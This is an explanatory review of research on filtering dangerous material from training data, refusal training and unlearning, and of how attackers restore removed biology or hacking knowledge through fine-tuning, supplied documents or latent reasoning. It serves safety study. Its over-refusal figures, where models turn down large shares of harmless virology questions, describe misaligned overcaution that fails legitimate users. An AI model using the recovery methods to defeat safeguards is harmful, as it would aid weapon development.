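Only one of the three filters made refusal training work better, but the result for token removal counts against the idea that a model has to learn a subject before it can learn to refuse questions about it. The refusal training used only questions and refusals, so a developer could train a model to refuse questions about weapons in the same way, without putting any of the removed answers back into the training data.

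Rathi and Radford repeated the experiment with a simpler form of refusal, producing a single special token. Token removal again did much better than no filter, and loss masking did about as well as no filter. The document-filtered model did slightly worse on health questions, but it now rarely refused everyday instructions. It could evidently distinguish the two kinds of question, so its earlier over-refusal may have come from the way it learned to write refusals in prose.

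The test was easy in that everyday instructions, such as a request to write a short poem, have little in common with questions about symptoms. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model would have answered a harmless question about cell biology, which is the kind of question a developer would worry about after filtering out material on biological weapons.

### Refusing what is unfamiliar

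Rathi and Radford think the model learns to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. After token removal, a word like "catheter" rarely appears in the training data. When refusal training pairs such words with refusals, the model only has to learn to refuse unfamiliar words. Toxic text is harder to recognise this way, because most of its words also appear in the harmless sentences that remain in the training data.

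This account fits the results for the two token filters. Loss masking leaves medical words in the context during training, so they are less unfamiliar to the model, and that model did no better than the unfiltered one. The account explains document filtering less well. Document filtering also kept many medical words out of the training text, more than loss masking did, yet its model did worst in the first experiment.

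Rathi and Radford tested whether filtered models can recognise medical text by training probes on the models' internal representations to label each token as medical or not. The probes were only slightly less accurate on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one, and the gap was smaller in larger models. A filtered model therefore contains enough information to recognise the removed subject, though a probe can't show whether that information affects its replies.

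Rathi and Radford also tested whether probes could distinguish two fields of medicine, using text from papers on neurology and on infectious disease and their smallest models, which have 61 million parameters. Probes on all the models distinguished either field from non-medical text about equally well. But probes on the token-filtered models were much worse at distinguishing the two fields from each other than probes on the unfiltered or document-filtered models. One would expect this if the token-filtered models mainly represent medical words as unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine control over several removed subjects, although larger models might do better.

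### What models do with unfamiliar questions

An earlier study supports the idea that fine-tuning teaches a model a default response to unfamiliar questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model can't learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question as easily as it can for familiar ones. It can still lower its overall loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually get. In their notation, the model learns the single distribution of answers

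$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the training answer to question $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. This distribution doesn't depend on the question, so the model can fall back on it whenever a question is unfamiliar.

Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on trivia questions in three ways. When every question was paired with its correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions were paired with "I don't know" instead, the model gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. In the third version, the researchers paired the same number of "I don't know" answers with randomly chosen questions, and how often the model said "I don't know" did not depend on how familiar the question was. The second model's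 behavior therefore depended on which questions were paired with "I don't know".

Training by reward works in a similar way. In one test, the model earned 2 points for a correct multiple-choice answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options is then worth

$$0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times (-3) = -1.75$$

points on average. When declining to answer also cost 3 points, the model guessed at unfamiliar questions. When declining cost nothing, it declined.

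In Rathi and Radford's experiment, nearly all the health questions were unfamiliar to the model trained with token removal, and every one was paired with a refusal. If Kang and colleagues are right, the model should then learn to refuse unfamiliar questions by default. It might also refuse harmless questions about obscure subjects it does not know. A test on everyday instructions would not reveal this over-refusal.

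Some researchers deliberately train a model to refuse where it lacks knowledge. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, point out that many unlearning methods leave a model producing gibberish or invented answers, while methods that only add refusals leave the knowledge in place. They want to erase the knowledge and also have the model refuse. To detect missing knowledge they calculate the model's free energy as it answers an input $x$:

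$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{v} e^{z_v / T},$$

where $z_v$ is the model's raw score for each possible next token $v$ and $T$ is a constant. If the model strongly favours some continuation, at least one score is high and the energy is low. High energy suggests that it has no answer ready. Yang and colleagues train the model to have high energy on the material they want to erase and low energy on everything else. When the energy passes a threshold, the system refuses.

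They report average improvements over earlier methods of about 25% for Llama models and 33% for Qwen models, across three unlearning tests that include WMDP. Their method trains the model to keep the erased material apart from the rest, so it doesn't rely on the model's ignorance alone. A model trained on filtered data doesn't get this training, so its energy might also be high on harmless questions that it can't answer.

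### Marking dangerous sentences instead of deleting them

In Token Inoculation, a method from Lee and colleagues, dangerous text stays in the training data but is marked with a special token that never appears in ordinary text, much like the warning tags in *Safety Pretraining*. The model also learns to give dangerous answers when the token is present and to refuse when it is absent.

The method starts from a finished chat model and has two stages:

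1. In continued pretraining, the model reads 5,000 of the papers on hazardous biology that accompany WMDP, along with 10,000 documents from Wikipedia. The special token stands before each sentence that scores as hazardous.
2. In fine-tuning, the model learns the answers to 2,000 multiple-choice questions based on the same papers, with the special token just before each answer. It also learns to refuse 500 of these questions when the token is missing. About 7,000 ordinary examples, including general conversations and school-level science, help it keep its other abilities.

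To score the sentences, Lee and colleagues collected some that contained words about manipulating organisms, such as "reverse genetics", and others that contained clinical words, such as "patient" or "symptom". A separate model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. If $\mathbf{m}$ is the average embedding of the manipulation sentences and $\mathbf{c}$ that of the clinical ones, a sentence with embedding $\mathbf{e}$ gets the score

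$$\cos(\mathbf{e},\, \mathbf{m} - \mathbf{c}).$$

A sentence scores higher the more it resembles the manipulation group. With a threshold of 0.15, the token marked 40.5% of the sentences in the hazardous papers. Many of these were probably harmless, because the score depends on wording and most gene-editing research is legitimate.

The developer's software never supplies the token once the model is in use, so the model should refuse. Token Inoculation reduced Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the biology part of WMDP from 79.2% to 17.9%, while its average accuracy on MMLU's biology, virology and non-science subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Lee and colleagues also trained a model on the same ordinary examples and refusals but without the dangerous answers. This plain refusal training reduced WMDP accuracy further, to 1.9%, but also reduced the MMLU average to 47.9%. RMU's results were closer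 to Token Inoculation's, with 22.9% on WMDP and 72.7% on MMLU.

Most of the damage from plain refusal training was over-refusal. The model trained this way refused 97 of MMLU's 166 virology questions (58.4%), while the model with Token Inoculation refused 33 (19.9%). The gap was smaller when the models had to write their own answers. The plain refusal model then refused 48.2% of the virology questions, and the Token Inoculation model refused 30.1%.

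The comparison probably understates how well plain refusal training can work. The results for plain refusal training varied greatly between the three training runs, so the averages are rough. The ordinary examples also included little or no advanced biology, so the model had little to learn from about still answering harmless virology questions. When Lee and colleagues applied Token Inoculation to cybersecurity, they added about 3,000 harmless security questions because they expected over-refusal without them. Similar examples might have helped plain refusal training in biology.

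Both stages of Token Inoculation seem to matter, since WMDP accuracy fell only to 36.9% without marks in the first stage. When the researchers marked only the most hazardous quarter of sentences, the model answered more WMDP questions correctly, and when they marked 86%, it lost accuracy in virology. They still had to decide which text was dangerous, much as they would have for a filter.

The method is unsuitable for open-weight models because the model keeps the dangerous knowledge. With the special token at the start of its reply, Qwen2.5-14B scored 80.4% on WMDP, slightly above its original score. Typing the token into a question made the model refuse even more often, but anyone with the weights could place the token in the reply. Lee and colleagues therefore intend the method only for models that run on the developer's servers.

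### Whether knowledge makes refusals more selective

According to Lee and colleagues, over-refusal differs because their model bases its refusal on the answer it would have given. The model has to represent the dangerous answer to give it when the token is present, and it learns to refuse using the same representation. A harmless question leads to a different answer, even if it is worded like a dangerous one.

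They looked for signs of this in the model's internal representations just before it replied. The two kinds of question overlapped considerably, with about 43% of the virology questions falling within the region that contained 90% of the WMDP questions. They then placed all the questions along the main axis from virology to WMDP. After plain refusal training, the model was about as likely to refuse a virology question as a WMDP question at the same point on that axis. With Token Inoculation, it refused up to 100% of WMDP questions at the hazardous end, but only about a third of the virology questions there.

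They also ran a randomised experiment. They changed some of the 2,000 dangerous answers to wrong ones, so that between 30% and 100% were correct, and kept the refusals and ordinary examples the same. They tested five levels with five training runs each and left out one run whose refusal rates fell outside limits they had set, which left 24. For each run they measured how much hazardous biology the model still knew when the token was present, and how selective its refusals were without it:

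$$\text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\text{refusal rate on harmless questions}}{\text{refusal rate on hazardous questions}}.$$

A model's selectivity is 1 if it refuses only hazardous questions and 0 if it refuses hazardous and harmless questions equally often. Based on the rates for written answers above, selectivity on virology would be about 0.66 for Token Inoculation and 0.49 for plain refusal training.

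Models that had kept more hazardous knowledge were more selective, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54. Lee and colleagues randomly assigned the share of correct answers in the training data, but the correlation is with knowledge measured afterwards, which also varied between runs for other reasons, so the randomisation supports it only indirectly. In a smaller experiment with longer written answers and 15 runs, selectivity had a correlation of 0.68 with measured knowledge and 0.52 with the assigned share. The second figure is better evidence that the training answers caused the change, but it doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge completely, because training on wrong answers may disrupt a model in other ways.

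### Refusing a whole subject or only part of it

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they test different distinctions. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse all medical questions and answer questions about everything else. Lee and colleagues wanted a model to refuse some biology questions and answer others. A model could do well at the first task by detecting unfamiliar words, but that would help little with the second. Rathi and Radford's probes are consistent with this, since their token-filtered models were bad at telling two medical fields apart.

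The models were also trained differently. Rathi and Radford trained theirs from scratch on filtered text, whereas all of Lee and colleagues' models had already learned a great deal of hazardous biology. Even the runs with the most wrong answers started from a model that scored 79.2% on WMDP. Their experiment shows what happens when fine-tuning makes such a model's answers worse. It isn't direct evidence that filtering makes refusals less selective, because it didn't test a model that had never read the material.

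This could matter when two questions use similar vocabulary. A medical student asks how the antibodies from a flu vaccine stop the virus from entering cells. Someone else asks how to alter a flu virus so that those antibodies no longer stop it. Both questions involve flu viruses and antibodies, but the first has a textbook answer and the second asks for help making a virus more dangerous.

If token removal has taken out all medical content, both questions will be unfamiliar to the model. It would probably refuse both if it had refusal training, and otherwise might invent answers. The developer would avoid the risk posed by the second question but would lose the student as a user.

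The developer could instead use a narrower filter that removes only text about making viruses more dangerous. The model would then learn how vaccines work and could answer the student. Unfamiliar words made refusal easy in Rathi and Radford's experiment, but this model would know nearly every word in the dangerous question, so it would probably lose that signal. It might refuse if its refusal training included similar requests, or it might try to work out an answer from the general virology it had learned, though the filter would make a correct answer less likely. Neither study tested this case.

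A model with Token Inoculation has read about both topics and should be more likely to answer the student and refuse the other person, but it would still make many mistakes. Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions about virology, 10 of them dangerous, and refuses at the rates Lee and colleagues measured for written answers. With Token Inoculation, it would refuse about 9 of the dangerous questions and 298 of the harmless ones. After plain refusal training, it would refuse 9 or 10 of the dangerous questions and 477 of the harmless ones. In both cases, at least 97% of the questions it refused would be harmless.

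Researchers could settle most of this question by training two models from scratch that differ only in whether a filter removed dangerous virology from the training data. Both models would get the same refusal training, which would include harmless virology questions with normal answers. The researchers would then compare how often each model refuses new virology questions, both dangerous and harmless.

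### How released models handle questions near the line

Tests of released models show that refusing selectively is hard even for models with a lot of biological knowledge. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) put 542 expert-written questions to 52 models. Models should refuse to answer 398 of these for ordinary users, on topics that cover catastrophic risks and dual-use research. The other 144 are harmless, but some, such as general questions about biosafety or the history of bioweapons, are close to dangerous subjects.

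The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the dangerous questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, but it also answered the smallest share of the harmless questions, 76.3%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, often because they refused few questions of any kind. Sonnet 4.6's mistakes were concentrated in harmless questions close to dangerous subjects, where Lee and colleagues also found over-refusal.

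A high refusal rate can therefore be misleading. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design tasks that differ only in their target. In one set, the user wants a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin on a US list of dangerous agents. The paper scores 19 models with Youden's $J$, which is in effect the refusal rate on dual-use tasks minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses 95% of dual-use tasks and 90% of harmless ones scores 0.05, while one that refuses 80% and 5% scores 0.75.

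Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, though six other models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without getting better at detecting dual-use tasks. But Weidener and colleagues classified tasks by target, using official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins. A task with a listed target could still be benign, since a protein that binds tightly to a toxin could be part of an antidote. A model could get a high score by recognising the listed names, without understanding what the user wanted to do. Even a filtered model could do that if it had learned the names from refusal training.

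A system separate from the model can decide which questions to refuse. Between May and July 2026, the share of dangerous questions in BioTIER that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to harmless questions hardly changed. Marshall and colleagues found that nearly all of the July refusals came from the service through which they reached the model, whereas none had in May. A developer could likewise put a classifier trained on dangerous examples in front of a filtered model. The classifier could then distinguish the student's question from the dangerous one even if the model could not, but only when the model runs on the developer's own servers.

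## How removed knowledge comes back

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's classifiers and try to supply the missing knowledge by training the model further or putting documents in the prompt. A capable model might also work out some of that knowledge from the harmless text left in its training data.

### Training the model on what it missed

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own filtered models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 papers that accompany WMDP's biology questions. Two passes through the papers took 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. This was a severe test, because the question writers had drawn on some of the same papers. The filtered models' scores rose but still ended below the unfiltered model's.

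For comparison, the researchers also attacked models protected by circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal representations when it processes text about the target domain. Like RMU, circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the weights but makes it hard to use. In earlier tests it had been among the hardest safeguards to undo, but filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by it.

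Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. A similar test had shown that refusal training and RMU left the knowledge in the weights, so this is good evidence that filtering had kept it out. It also means that someone who fine-tunes a filtered model for an ordinary purpose is unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge.

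O'Brien and colleagues attacked filtered models by distorting their internal representations as the models answered questions. Under this attack, the models did surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not on the fill-in version. The researchers suspect that the attack brought out a general skill at multiple-choice tests, not knowledge of biology.

Ten thousand steps is not much work for an attacker. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run takes about 10 hours on a single H200 chip, or $50 at $5 an hour, and that reversing the safeguard costs less than $100. The second estimate goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the filtered models had not caught up when the run ended, and nobody knows how much longer they would have needed. But O'Brien and colleagues agree that computation is not the main obstacle. Anyone with the skill and equipment to run 100 steps could run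 several thousand more for very little extra money.

O'Brien and colleagues think the obstacle to restoring removed knowledge may be data. Since WMDP cost more than $200,000 to create, they suggest that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands. WMDP's cost is a poor guide to the attacker's, since it includes paying experts to write the questions, and the papers come from a public database. But WMDP is a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, and text that would really help someone build a weapon may be much harder to find. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not release the full set of documents they had removed. They also note that researchers know little about how the effort put into a fine-tuning dataset affects what a model learns from it.

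### When the missing data is public

The data needed to restore a protein model's removed knowledge is easy to get, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the viral proteins they had withheld and counted a model as recovered once it matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how much computation this took for models trained without viral proteins or similar proteins from other organisms. One exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations and costs a little over $3 at the prices they assume.

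| Parameters | Predicting viral proteins (exaFLOPs) | Ranking viral mutations (exaFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The figures are ranges because the researchers tested each model only every few hundred steps. Even the most expensive recovery took no more than 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost no more than $79. The fine-tuned models became slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins, but that would matter little to an attacker.

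Training on harmless data also restored some of the lost ability, which it did not do in the language models. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model in ranking viral mutations, and 33% of the gap on a separate set of viral tests. The model presumably became better at judging mutations in general. An unfiltered model given the same training also improved and stayed well ahead.

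### Whether larger models are harder to restore

Findings differ on how recovery changes as models grow. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers until each predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. Larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation to reach that point, whereas in the protein study they needed a larger share.

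Much of this conflict could come from how the two groups set the length of pretraining. Suppose that a model with $N$ parameters, pretrained on $D$ tokens, needs $R$ tokens of fine-tuning to recover, and that $R$ grows in proportion to $N^r$. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model about 315 billion tokens. The share $R/D$ therefore changes as

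$$\frac{R}{D} \propto N^{\,r-1} \quad \text{when } D \text{ grows with } N, \qquad \frac{R}{D} \propto N^{\,r} \quad \text{when } D \text{ is fixed}.$$

For any $r$ between 0 and 1, the share falls under the first arrangement and rises under the second, even if the models behave identically. The protein results fit this, since they imply an $r$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 between 150 million and 650 million parameters.

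The trend above that size is uncertain, because the largest protein model may have needed more or fewer tokens than the 650-million-parameter model. The largest model needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, and it uses 4.1 times as much computation per token. Training the smaller model on the same number of tokens would take 3.4 to 5.9 exaFLOPs, a range that includes the 4.1 to 4.6 it actually needed.

There may also be a real difference between the domains. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical documents, the number of tokens needed for recovery fell slightly with model size, from 0.13 million at 113 million parameters to 0.10 million at 1.03 billion, so $r$ was a little below zero. Maiwald and colleagues describe two opposing effects: larger models learn faster from each step of fine-tuning, but filtering also leaves them further behind. The second effect was stronger in their protein models but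 may not be in medicine.

The share of pretraining tokens needed to restore removed knowledge can be used to estimate an attacker's costs from a developer's training budget. The largest protein model needed up to 0.4%. If the same were true of a language model that cost $10 million to train, restoring the knowledge would cost up to about $40,000. At the roughly 0.0005% that Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model needed, it would cost about $50.

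All of these filters were still harder to undo than unlearning. Rathi and Radford found that, for their largest models, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, an unlearning method. Loss masking took 3 times as many, and token removal took 13 times as many. The RMU models started with a much higher loss on medical text, but it dropped almost as soon as fine-tuning began. The gap between RMU and filtering widened as the models grew.

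### Putting the documents in the prompt

An attacker who has the right documents may not need to train the model at all. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of WMDP's biology papers. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory, a non-expert would find hard, and anyone could answer after reading the abstract. When each question came with its abstract, the filtered models could use the text to make up for the biology they hadn't learned, and they did well, much like the unfiltered model.

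Circuit breaking helps here because it affects how a model processes a subject, wherever the text comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed to answer the questions even when given the abstract. Another version added latent adversarial training, in which the model is trained to withstand deliberate distortions of its internal representations. Across all the attacks tested, filtering and circuit breaking together resisted better than either one alone.

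No tested defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together, probably because fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking and the documents then provide the facts that the filter removed. An attack on protein models could work similarly. Maiwald and colleagues point out that some of these models look up related sequences as they run, so filtering their training data may achieve less.

These questions show that a filtered model can understand a dangerous text, but not that it can help an attacker. A person who has the abstract could also answer them. A harder test would be a task that requires many documents and a lot of planning, where a model might save its user months of study. Such tasks are easier to attempt with a model that can search the web, since it can find the documents itself.

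### Working it out from what remains

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues studied whether a model can infer a censored fact from hints scattered across its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and five places identified only by numbers, such as "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the numbered place it was paired with, so no single example revealed the answer. The fine-tuned model could then say, without writing out any reasoning, that City 50337 was Paris. It could also name the country and a typical food.

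In one of four other tasks, the model saw only individual coin flips and had to state how biased the coin was. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the two were compared, but both were unreliable. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some simple mathematical functions from examples of their inputs and outputs.

The comparison with filtering is loose. The model was trained on about 5,000 examples about each place, far more than the hints a filter is likely to leave about one laboratory technique. It had also already learned about Paris and only had to recognise the city under another name. Existing knowledge was also involved in a later finding described in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), in which a model trained to give bird names from the 19th century began to behave as if it lived then. If a filter has removed a fact everywhere,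 the model cannot recognise it and has to infer it from other facts.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested whether models can combine two facts. It taught Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o invented facts, then asked questions that required two facts to answer. When the models had to answer at once, they failed if both facts were new to them but could succeed if they had known one since pretraining. They did well with two new facts when they could write out their reasoning first.

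Stronger models are better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026), Ryan Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and did not let them reason in writing before answering.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
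| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Guessing the most common answer would score under 5%, and every model was at or near chance on four steps. The results for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from prompts with the numbers 1 to 300 added after the question, which gave the models more tokens to compute over. The Gemini figures may be too high because the model has no setting to turn off its reasoning, so Greenblatt had to use a workaround.

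Models of the size that researchers have filtered so far can barely work out missing facts from the ones they have. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. Each prompt gave three people's birth years, along with three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. The model had to combine the two kinds of statement to find a birth year. Most of the models scored near the 33% expected from guessing, and the best reached about 50%, although they almost never failed when the answer took one step. The *Deep Ignorance* models, with 6.9 billion parameters, were therefore probably too small to piece together much of what the filter had removed, so their low scores don't show how a much stronger model would do after the same filtering.

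A model that can write out its reasoning is less limited, since it can work through one step at a time. Developers then have to check that reasoning as well as the final answer. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a reasoning model treated with RMU gave wrong final answers to WMDP questions while its written reasoning still contained clues to the right ones. RMU leaves knowledge in the weights, so the result doesn't carry over directly to filtering, but a test that counts only final answers could miss knowledge that a filtered model had worked out in its reasoning.

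Nobody has yet measured how much removed knowledge a strong model can rebuild. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a test in which researchers would remove a result from a model, along with everything that leads directly to it, then ask the model to derive the result again from only basic axioms and tools. They would check the answer with a proof checker or hidden software tests. *Introducing talkie*, a 2026 announcement of a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on text from before 1931, suggests a historical version of this test. The cut-off date filters out everything discovered later, so researchers can test whether the model arrives at ideas such as Alan Turing's 1936 account of computing machines.

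Both proposals suit mathematics and engineering better than biology. Mathematicians can derive a theorem from axioms, but biologists have to measure which mutations help a virus spread, because reasoning can only narrow down the candidates. The protein study partly supports this. The models that Maiwald and colleagues trained mostly needed data on a virus family to predict its proteins well, but the largest also learned a little from similar non-viral proteins, so that need may shrink as models improve.

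### Training against the target domain

Filtering keeps a model from learning a subject during pretraining but does nothing to stop it from learning that subject later. Glarou and Jaggi tried to make later learning harder with a method called DETER, which filters the corpus and then uses some of the removed documents as negative examples during pretraining.

In an ordinary training step, the model's weights $\theta$ move in the direction that lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on retained text. After every 50 such steps, DETER adds one step that raises the loss on text from the target domain. In simplified form, the two updates are

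$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{retained}}(\theta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the current size of an ordinary step and $c$ sets how strong the suppression is. Glarou and Jaggi used $c = 5$ for most models and 3 for the largest. The extra steps add roughly 2% to the number of training steps.

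Training software keeps a running average of recent updates and uses it to smooth the next one. When ordinary and suppression steps shared these averages, the model looked much worse at medicine, but it recovered from nearly all of the extra damage within the first few steps of an attack. Sharing also harmed the model's ability in biology far more than separate averages did, so DETER keeps them separate.

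The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered documents. The researchers applied RMU to a model that had already been trained on filtered documents.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
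| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from 3-fold in the smallest model to 20-fold in the largest. It did modest damage to other subjects. In the largest model, DETER raised the loss on biology questions by 0.59 compared with no filtering. Document filtering alone raised it by 0.44, and token filtering and RMU by about 1. In the smallest model, DETER damaged biology roughly twice as much as document filtering did. Starting the suppression 60% of the way through pretraining made the removed knowledge somewhat harder to restore, but at 521 million parameters it also did more damage to biology.

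Recovery takes very little data or money in absolute terms. The largest model needed 2.09 million tokens to recover, or 0.010% of what it had seen in pretraining. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues use, DETER raises the cost of the computation from about a fifth of a cent to about four cents. Glarou and Jaggi state that every model they tested reached the unfiltered model's loss within the attacks they ran.

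But a model can reach that loss without learning medicine. The 0.10 million tokens that undid document filtering are about 75,000 words, which is too little text to teach medicine. Much of the early improvement probably comes from picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers. This may help explain why these models seemed so much easier to restore than those of O'Brien and colleagues, who tested facts. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models and scored them on medical questions, the DETER models still ended up worse than the document-filtered ones, but no worse than the token-filtered ones. DETER's large advantage over token filtering therefore applied to the loss on papers and didn't last on questions.

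It's also unclear whether DETER leaves a model with less medical knowledge or just leaves that knowledge in a form that takes longer to recover. If the knowledge is still there, someone may find a faster way to recover it, as happened with RMU.

### Filtering as one layer among several

Kyle O'Brien, who led the training and filtering for *Deep Ignorance*, wrote in autumn 2026 that the paper may have been too optimistic, because it showed what filtering can achieve when it should have stressed that filtering is not enough for open-weight models. The paper did report that an attacker can get around filtering by fine-tuning the model or supplying documents that contain the removed knowledge, but he thinks he should have given these weaknesses more weight.

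O'Brien's reasons come from how people now use AI. In 2025 he argued that these attacks mattered less than they seemed to, because someone who already had the documents, or a tool to search for them, could read them without the model. He now says this reasoning was too tied to the chatbots of the time. He knows how to program and still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. An attacker with the right papers could similarly gain a lot from a model that reads them, plans the work and carries out parts of it. O'Brien concludes that a robust safeguard would have to stop an open-weight model both from learning the dangerous subject later and from reasoning about it when the material is supplied in the prompt. He believes this will take new science, not just scaling up known techniques.

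The case for filtering as one safeguard among several is strongest for models that stay on the developer's servers. Outsiders can't freely retrain such a model, and the developer can screen the documents they paste in. If a jailbreak gets past those checks, a filtered model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal. With an open-weight model, filtering still forces an attacker to find suitable data and learn to use it, which will stop some people.

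Combining safeguards on an open-weight model adds less protection than it would if they failed independently. Fine-tuning weakens both circuit breaking and filtering, so someone with the skill to defeat one has much of what they need to defeat the other. If an attacker had a one in ten chance of getting past each safeguard, the chance of getting past both would be one in a hundred if they were independent, but it is higher when the same skill helps defeat both.

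Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to restore the removed knowledge. They find their results encouraging for restricting data, because their models depended so heavily on data from each virus family. This would work only for data that is not already public.

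## Filtering in models that developers have released

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, has published one of the few before-and-after comparisons of a filter in a large released model. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking-related data from the model's training before offering the weights for download. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026). It is about 400 times as large as the *Deep Ignorance* models.

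### What Moonshot removed

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during development, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced this skill to text about security in the mid-training data, which the model reads after pretraining, and to some security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

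The filter apparently was not applied to the original pretraining data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) says the data came out of "the training corpus", which could mean all of it, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", the company's previous model. If so, K3 had already finished pretraining and had probably learned from whatever hacking material its web data contained. Kimi is therefore a poor test of what filtering from the start of pretraining, as O'Brien and colleagues did for their biology models, could do against hacking.

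### Two tasks out of 21

Moonshot measured the effect on its own test of real, recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the Node.js software platform and the Exim mail server. For each task, the model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and gets up to three attempts. It has to write an exploit that runs code of its choosing in an isolated environment, and retrieve a hidden string to prove it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for K3 and for a competing open model from DeepSeek. The last column is calculated from the scores.

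| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the filter | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

All four scores are consistent with a test of 21 tasks. If the test is that small, the filtered version solved two fewer tasks, which could easily be chance. If two equally good versions differed on only two tasks, the same version would solve both about half the time. Moonshot attributes the gap to filtering, and that may well be right, but a test this small can't establish it.

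Even if the results are taken at face value, the filter had a limited effect. The unfiltered version gained 57.2 points over K3 and the released one gained 47.7, so the filter prevented about a sixth of the improvement. It did double the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Antipov points out that the test supplies the vulnerable code and a hint, so a score of 81% doesn't mean that Kimi could break into eight out of ten programs.

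Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", rather than to remove the skill completely. It says the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By its own figures, the filter lowered K3.1 Pro from slightly above DeepSeek's model to slightly below it.

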